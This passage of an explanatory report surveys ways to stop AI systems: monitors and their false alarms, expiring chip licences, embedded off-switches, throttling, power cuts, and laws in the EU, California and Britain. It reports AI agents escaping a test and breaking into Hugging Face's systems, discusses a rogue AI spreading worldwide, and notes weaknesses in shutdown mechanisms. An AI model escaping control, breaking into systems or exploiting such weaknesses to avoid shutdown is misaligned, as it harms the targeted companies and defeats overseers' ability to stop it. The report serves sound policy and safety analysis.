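In a shutdown path, such a limit might let a learned monitor trigger a stop but never delay or cancel one. A faulty monitor could then cause unnecessary stops, but it couldn't block a stop that came from a person or a simple timer. Dangers that the monitor missed would still need a separate safeguard.

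Spurious trips could be very common, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that caught 99 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, and about ten would be real. If every alarm stopped an agent, about 99 percent of the stops would be unnecessary.

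Sending the alarms to people would avoid most of those stops, but it would add a delay, and somebody who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one. The regulators also warn that an AI system may work so well for so long that its supervisors stop paying attention and are no longer an effective backup. The manual scram at Salem worked only because an operator was watching the plant and had a switch that did not rely on the stuck latches releasing by themselves.

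## Which proposals would make AI chips and data centres stop by default?

An AI chip would stop by default if it needed a licence to run and each licence soon expired. Several groups have published designs for such chips since 2024, mostly to make smuggled chips useless. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and placed built-in off-switches for chips among the methods that seem possible but have no working prototype. People can already close a customer's account or cut a building's power, but the computers keep running until somebody acts.

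### Licences that run out

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, described the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from working unless it had a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such a module secure enough, and noted that some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

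RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a similar scheme in the same month. Its supporters call it offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that could reach chips through an update to their firmware, the basic software that runs a device. Each licence would be a small file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain count of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator would sign the file with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature. The chip would then follow four steps:

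1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a valid licence that it hasn't used before.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and does no computing until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records that licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

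This is a de-energise-to-trip stop in which permission plays the role of the current that holds up a reactor's control rods. Nobody has to find the chip or get a message to it to stop it. The chip enforces the expiry itself, whereas the computer leases described earlier rely on a program to detect that its time is up.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the update could reach chips within a year. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had published a description of its H100 that suggested the chip already had the necessary security features. Petrie also expected the work to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some products in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to tell one kind of computing from another. Petrie made these estimates as an outsider without access to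 the chips' internal designs. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

### How long a refusal takes

Suppose a regulator issues 30-day licences and decides to stop a chip. The chip runs until its current licence ends, up to 30 days later. If the decision comes at a random point in the cycle, the average wait is 15 days. If the regulator decided to stop many chips with evenly spread renewal dates, about one in thirty would stop each day.

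Shorter licences stop chips sooner but leave less time to repair an issuer that has broken down. If every chip renews at the last moment, even a brief breakdown stops some of them. If they renew halfway through, every chip has at least half a term left when a breakdown begins, but this also delays a deliberate stop.

| Licence term | Average delay if chips renew at expiry | Average delay if chips renew halfway | Issuer outage that chips can survive if they renew halfway |
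|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 5.25 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 22.5 days | 15 days |

The longest possible delay is the full term in both cases. In a later design, Petrie suggests terms of several days, so that people have time to restore a lost connection, set up a satellite link or carry the licences to the site on a storage device. A delay of days might be acceptable for a stolen chip, but it would be far too long for an AI agent breaking into other companies' computers.

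Actual delays could be longer than the table shows, because Petrie's chips count their own work instead of reading a clock. This avoids the clock errors that can disrupt a lease, but a chip that runs half the time would take 60 days to use up a 30-day allowance. A chip might also hold several licences to avoid interruptions, and it would stop only after using them all. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

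The chip's memory may also limit how short the licences can be. Petrie's most secure way of recording a used licence relies on spare space in memory that the chip can write to only once, and there may be room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip could record 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh authorisation every time, which needs less memory but a more complicated system.

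How far stopping is the default also depends on how the issuer works. Petrie mentions that a regulator could approve chips in advance and sign their requests immediately. If a computer signs the requests, the chips will still stop when that computer breaks down. But if the regulator's staff stop paying attention, it will keep issuing licences, and somebody will have to intervene to stop a chip. A watchdog timer fails in the same way when a faulty program keeps resetting it. Requiring a person to approve each renewal would solve this, but would require longer licence terms or a lot of staff.

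### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's second design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), puts the check into the chip's circuits instead of its firmware. Thousands of small security blocks would be scattered across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as sending a piece of data left or right. A block would work only while it had an allowance. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch and says it is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

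To get a new allowance, a block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner would normally pass to the issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

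Each allowance also starts at zero when the chip powers on. This would make a power cut harder to undo, because a site full of these chips would need new licences as well as electricity to restart.

The stop is very reliable because one stopped block is enough to make the chip's results wrong. It can fail only if a great many blocks fail to act. But having many blocks also makes spurious stops more likely, because any block could stop by mistake. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of a spurious stop that year. That would hardly matter in a large data centre, since Google's engineers assumed in their simulations that every chip would fail about once a year anyway.

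A design error common to all the blocks would be much worse. Petrie recommends putting several different kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none, so that one flaw can't disable the whole stop mechanism. Nuclear regulators chose the same remedy for common-cause failures. Using different kinds doesn't protect the chip's owner, though, because an error that wrongly stopped just one kind of block would still stop the chip. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use but expects ordinary checks on chip components to keep the risk low.

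Nobody has made a chip with these blocks. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what is already in use.

### A supervisor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enclose each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor, which would monitor every instruction and data transfer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) summarises how the parts fit together.

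A supervisor with that much information could not only check a licence but also, for example, count the calculations in a training run and enforce an agreed limit. According to Ansari, the operating licences would expire unless an authority renewed them, and the designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) says the designs would be open for anyone to inspect, so that countries that distrust each other could still rely on them.

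If the box detected somebody breaking in, it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. This is the nearest equivalent to ejecting SNAP-10A's reflector, since no later command could reverse it. It also has the same disadvantage, because a false alarm would destroy a working chip.

FlexHEGs are still a concept. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers both new chips with a built-in supervisor and equipment added to existing designs. Ansari finds a single supervisor easier to protect than thousands of separate blocks, but notes that it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the box. The designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may have to give up some security.

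### Slowing down instead of stopping

In RAND's 2024 version of offline licensing, which Ansari summarises, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. A mistaken expiry would be less disruptive because the owner could still use the machine for small jobs. But a data centre with 100,000 expired chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 normal ones, which is too little for the largest training runs but could be enough to run a finished model. SNAP-10A had a similar weakness, since it could have idled at low power for centuries with its reflector on.

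In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that would slow AI programs by limiting the chip's memory system. They object to switching off the whole chip because that would also stop harmless work and create a single point of failure. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80 percent. The slowdown settled within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

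Shrinking the chip's shared cache, a store of recently used data, slowed a language model by as much as 80 percent while it read its input but barely affected it while it wrote its answer. Adding delays to the same cache slowed writing but barely affected reading. A chip would therefore need more than one of these controls to slow a model in both phases.

Cutting a chip's speed by 80 percent turns a one-hour job into a five-hour job. Ma and Forzani argue that this would give people time to investigate when they aren't sure anything is wrong, with less disruption than a complete shutdown. However, the chip runs at full speed until it receives a trigger, and Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would detect the danger. If the trigger comes from outside, somebody might block it. This is an energise-to-trip design, so it acts much faster than an expiring licence but doesn't act by default.

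They also point out that most of the licensing proposals are meant to stop people who shouldn't have the chips. A misbehaving AI system might be running on chips whose owner bought them legally and renewed every licence on time. The issuer could still refuse the next renewal, but only if it knew about the problem.

### Cutting off a site or a network

A cloud company can stop a customer's program by suspending the account. Ansari rates this as ready for use and notes that it is already common. Suspension has no effect on computers the customer owns or rents from somebody else.

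An AI developer can also stop offering a model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users after the US government told it to bar foreigners from them. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). That is far quicker than waiting for a week-long licence to expire. But the withdrawal depended on the company's cooperation, and withdrawing a model from users doesn't delete it.

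These methods work only if somebody knows where the dangerous program is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that to switch off an AI, people must spot the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach and interrupt it without causing something worse. An incident in July 2026 shows how tracing can go wrong. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

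Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing the source. But until OpenAI traced the agents, outsiders would not have known which building's power to cut, and an issuer of chip licences would not have known whose renewal to refuse. In a case like this, the time needed to find the source would add to the delays in the table above.

People who know where a data centre is can cut its power if they also shut off its backup supply. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes how a data centre may shift some of its load to local storage when the grid has a fault.

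A sudden cut also affects other electricity users. When a large data centre disconnects abruptly, the grid's frequency and the local voltage can rise. Reconnecting the site quickly can lower both. A planned emergency stop would have to account for these effects, and may need to allow time for the site to power down.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what might be left to try if a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world. It examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It leaves out cutting power to data centres and dividing up networks because those work only locally. Vermeer still expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy, and prefers them wherever people can identify the target.

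The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and nobody knows how much it would damage the computers inside. The explosions could also wreck the power grid, and other countries could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

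The second measure is to shut down the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, so Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are based in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not depend on the names. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to remove it from each computer without using the internet to coordinate.

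The last measure is to release specialised AI programs that would delete the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. These don't exist yet, and Vermeer warns that they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread this far. Someone would have to start each of the three measures deliberately, and each would need many things to go right at once. The study doesn't compare them with expiring licences, but its findings suggest that any dependable stop has to be in place before an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly calls for immediate investment in resilience, because in some incidents regaining control would be impossible rather than extremely costly.

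| Method | What is taken away | If nobody acts | Time to take effect | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Permission to compute | The chip stops | Until the chip's licences run out | Design on paper |
| Security blocks | Permission to perform essential operations | The chip stops | Until the allowance runs out, probably days | Design on paper |
| FlexHEG | Permission to compute | The chip stops | Until the licence expires | Concept |
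| RAND's offline licence | 99 percent of performance | The chip slows down | Until the licence expires | Proposal; Intel sells a similar feature |
| Memory throttling | Up to 80 percent of performance | The chip runs normally | Under a tenth of a millisecond after the trigger | Simulated |
| Suspended account | Access to rented computers | The program runs | As soon as the provider acts | In use |
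| Site power cut | Mains and backup electricity | The site runs | At once when all supplies are off | Possible now |
| Internet shutdown | Connections between sites | The internet runs | About a day for the naming system | Never tried worldwide |

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. China's regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its arguments should still be answered.

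In its statement, Nvidia calls built-in kill switches a gift to hackers and hostile governments, because one flaw could disable computers everywhere. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. The company's main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that gave the US government a backdoor and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia says customers should have optional software that they control, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

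Some of Nvidia's objections don't apply to an openly licensed chip. Nvidia objects mainly to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a buyer would know about a licence from the start. CNAS argues that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or back doors. The scheme would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, not the processors inside most scanners and cars. In a December paper, CNAS (2024) similarly contrasted a notorious design from the US National Security Agency with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that keeps unauthorised software off iPhones.

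The Apple comparison is only partly convincing, because the Secure Enclave mostly protects the owner of the phone. An operating licence lets someone else stop a machine the owner has paid for, so Nvidia's comparison to a parking brake is fair in that respect. CNAS would exempt the chip inside a scanner, but a hospital may also rely on software running on licensed chips in a distant data centre.

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because every licensing scheme has an issuer. *Resourced Authority* (2026) observes that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority over the chips. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would shut down permanently as their licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of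 chips and requiring several parties to sign.

The number of signatures a chip needs greatly affects how often it fails to renew its licence. If three issuers are each unreachable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, a chip that needs all three signatures will be unable to renew about 3 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a chip with only one issuer. If the chip needs only two of the three, the figure falls to about 0.03 percent, and one stolen key is not enough to issue a licence. But no single issuer can then stop the chips, and issuers that use the same software might fail together.

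*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the security of an off-switch as an open research question. One of its concerns is that a misaligned AI system (one with goals its makers didn't intend) might use the switch to shut down other AI systems. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off. It is also unclear how well licensed chips would resist tampering by someone with physical access to them.

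### Chips already in use

A licensing scheme that needs new hardware would not affect chips people already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such scheme during the transition. Petrie's firmware version could cover some older chips, but only if their owners installed it. Governments could require the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

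Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 and about 6 percent after 40. The unlicensed chips that still worked could train or run anything that they can today.

CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for the engineering. The chips would then need another four years to spread widely enough, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. If firms had begun in earnest when Ansari's review appeared in April 2026, the scheme would have been in place between late 2031 and early 2034.

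### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is the US bill closest to these proposals. It would require exporters to check where chips are, which doesn't stop a chip from running. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and make exporters report evidence of smuggling or tampering.

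*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them illegally. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and periodic visits by inspectors could be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random, since a smuggler could prepare for a scheduled visit.

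A stricter option is for the chip to report its location by exchanging signals with servers at known places. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says adding the feature shouldn't take Nvidia much work.

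In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Shao (2026) argues in a law journal that the bill could harm American chip companies without achieving its security aims.

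Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, which would turn a location check into an off-switch by making a chip stop working if it can't prove where it is. The chip would have an expiring authorisation that each successful location check renews. This would stop a chip smuggled into a forbidden country, but not one running a dangerous program in an approved data centre.

In November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills. The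 most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

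## Who may stop an AI system, and what do laws require?

Most laws on stopping AI systems give somebody the right to order a stop, but few also require a stop that works when the system doesn't cooperate. The two texts that came closest to requiring this were a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a 2026 amendment to a British bill that Parliament was still considering in mid-November.

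### The European stop button

The best-known rule on stopping AI systems is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help run a power grid. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires more than a bare off switch because it mentions a safe state, so the maker has to consider what happens after the stop. But it doesn't specify what the button must act on. A switch that cuts the power would qualify, and apparently so would a button that sends the software a request to stop, as long as the software stopped in the maker's tests. Article 15, on robustness, mentions fail-safe plans only as an option.

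The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Commission can only give orders. The developer has to carry out the withdrawal and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

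### California's full shutdown

Under California's SB 1047, developers could not have begun training their largest models until they had a way to shut them down. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training and every copy and modified version of the model under the developer's control.

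The bill defined a shutdown by its result, so a command that the model could ignore would not have met the requirement. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. This shutdown would have worked from outside the model and without the developer's help, making it the closest equivalent to a reflector release in any of these texts. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

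The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if somebody could switch it off. By then the sponsors of the bill, California's SB 1047, had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. This answered much of her objection, but it also meant that downloaded copies could keep running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

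SB 53, which California passed a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally, and how they would respond to serious incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

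### Promises and service orders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those limits, they would not develop or deploy it. The promise covers only the decision to develop or deploy a model. A company could keep it and still have no reliable way to stop a model that was already running, although some news reports called the promise a kill switch.

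China's binding rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. The rules cover services offered to the public in China and exclude models that a company only develops or uses itself. As with the European Commission's power, a suspension order depends on the provider to carry it out.

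### What developers say about their own models

The leading developers' public documents mostly ask the model to accept being stopped. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. These instructions are useful only if training has made the model follow them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, instead treats a model's possible interference with shutdown as a risk to assess.

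None of these documents gives a tested time for stopping a model that the company runs internally, and actual events are more informative. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can cut off a public service quickly, because its own servers control whether requests are answered. Stopping an internal system may be slower, since OpenAI took four days to discover that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own.

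A company can also restart a model it has withdrawn if it keeps the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists.

### Emergency powers over British data centres

The most detailed public argument about a government off-switch has been over Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give directions in the interests of national security. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have gone further, allowing regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment, and 11 others backed it, including two Conservatives.

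The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Much of the amendment dealt with whether the order would work. The regulations would have to make data-centre operators:

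- install whatever equipment they needed to comply
- keep a secure channel open to the minister
- hold regular emergency exercises
- investigate the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting.

An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them or was about to, the regulations could let the officials close the premises and turn off the systems themselves.

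The exercises may be the most valuable part. At the Salem nuclear plant, the automatic scram failed twice before anyone noticed the first failure. A drill at a data centre could reveal a stuck breaker or a forgotten backup generator before an emergency. The amendment did not specify whether the required equipment would cut the power or only send a command to software, so ministers would have had to decide that in the regulations.

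The definitions counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, had access to it. A model that a developer was testing internally might not qualify, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. British officials also couldn't close a data centre in another country, even if British hospitals relied on a model running there.

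MPs debated the amendment with many others on 16 June 2026. In September, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in the House of Lords, proposing an AI kill switch and a power to shut down data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers were by then considering a narrower power to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

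The government's October plans were more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI argued that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks (Narayan, 2026). The statement promised plans for containing the damage when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how organisations should report near misses. It did not announce a power to shut anything down. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

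The bill was still awaiting a major vote on 16 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). A House of Lords committee had just criticised its security standards as too weak.

British guidance already goes further than the proposed law in one respect. In August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, published interim advice for organisations that build or run AI agents. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the agency tells them to have a kill switch and not to rely on safety features inside the model. The agency also tells them to decide first how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and to use stronger controls for agents with more freedom. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), it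 also recommends tight limits on access and sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted part of a computer system. The advice is voluntary, but it is the clearest official statement that stopping an AI system shouldn't depend on the system itself.

| Rule | Who can stop the system | Must the stop work without the system's cooperation? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system | Not stated | Binding once it applies |
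| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The developer, at the Commission's request | No | Binding |
| California SB 1047 | The developer or the computing provider | In effect, yes | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Nobody in particular | No | Binding |
| Seoul commitments | The developer | No | Voluntary |
| China's generative AI rules | The provider, on a regulator's order | No | Binding |
| Sobel's amendment | The operator or officials, on a minister's order | Left to regulations | Proposed |
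| UK cyber agency's advice | The organisation running the agent | Largely, yes | Voluntary |

### Who should hold the switch?

A mechanism that can stop an AI system without its cooperation can also stop it without its users' consent. A hospital could lose its software because a minister was mistaken or somebody forged the order. An electrical fault could also trigger the stop, as one did on the SNAP-10A reactor.

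The main arguments for giving a single authority the power to stop an AI system are speed and accountability. One minister can act faster than a committee, and Parliament knows whom to question afterwards. Narayan's point about companies also applies here, since a developer that loses money with every hour of downtime is poorly placed to judge alone when to stop.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, distrusts that much discretion. Smith criticizes a government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, demand tests and punish refusal. The government introduced it so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. Smith also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and already gets some of them late, citing research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases there compared with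 the United States. These objections concern inspection and testing, and a power reserved for catastrophes would interfere much less with developers' everyday work. But the complaint about too little parliamentary scrutiny applies even more strongly to a shutdown power, because a minister would use it in a hurry and on incomplete evidence.

Sobel's amendment relied mainly on checks after the event. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Under the amendment, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation only if officials had used their enforcement powers. An operator that promptly obeyed a mistaken order, and its customers, would have had to seek a remedy elsewhere.

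Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of the same June debate, also includes several warnings about remote kill switches in Chinese equipment. One MP said that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of imported buses. That was somewhat overstated. Oslo's transport operator had reported in 2025 that the manufacturer could reach a bus's power controls to update its software, and could in theory use this access to stop the bus. But the example shows that a remote connection can serve as an off-switch even if nobody designed it as one. The secure channel in Sobel's amendment would have been designed as an off-switch, which would have made it a target for the same hostile states.

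Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, pointed out that the US, an ally, had just issued an order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. Kelly makes the related argument that a British kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms rely on foreign technology. MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy on that reliance, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

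Some of the chip-licence designs require several people or governments to agree, which protects against one bad decision. Requiring agreement for an emergency order makes wrongful stops rarer but necessary ones harder to obtain. Suppose three officials make mistakes independently, and each would wrongly order a stop in 1 percent of false alarms and wrongly refuse one in 10 percent of real emergencies.

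| Approvals needed | Wrongful stop in a false alarm | No stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring two out of three officials to approve a stop is probably a worse compromise than it looks, because real officials are unlikely to be so independent. If all three read the same mistaken intelligence report, they may all approve the same wrongful stop. If the decision is made by governments, a country whose companies own the AI system may also refuse for commercial reasons, however good the evidence is.

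Automatic lapse, the principle behind Petrie's chip licences, stops an AI system if the authorities do nothing. This offers some protection against pressure on officials. Someone who wants to keep the system running under an emergency power only has to frighten or deceive a minister into waiting, but under automatic lapse they would have to get a renewal signed.

The power to refuse renewal can also be abused, because whoever issues the permissions could demand concessions each time one expired. A refusal is less visible than an order. Sobel's amendment would have required a minister to explain a shutdown to Parliament, but an issuer could let a permission expire without explanation unless the law required one.
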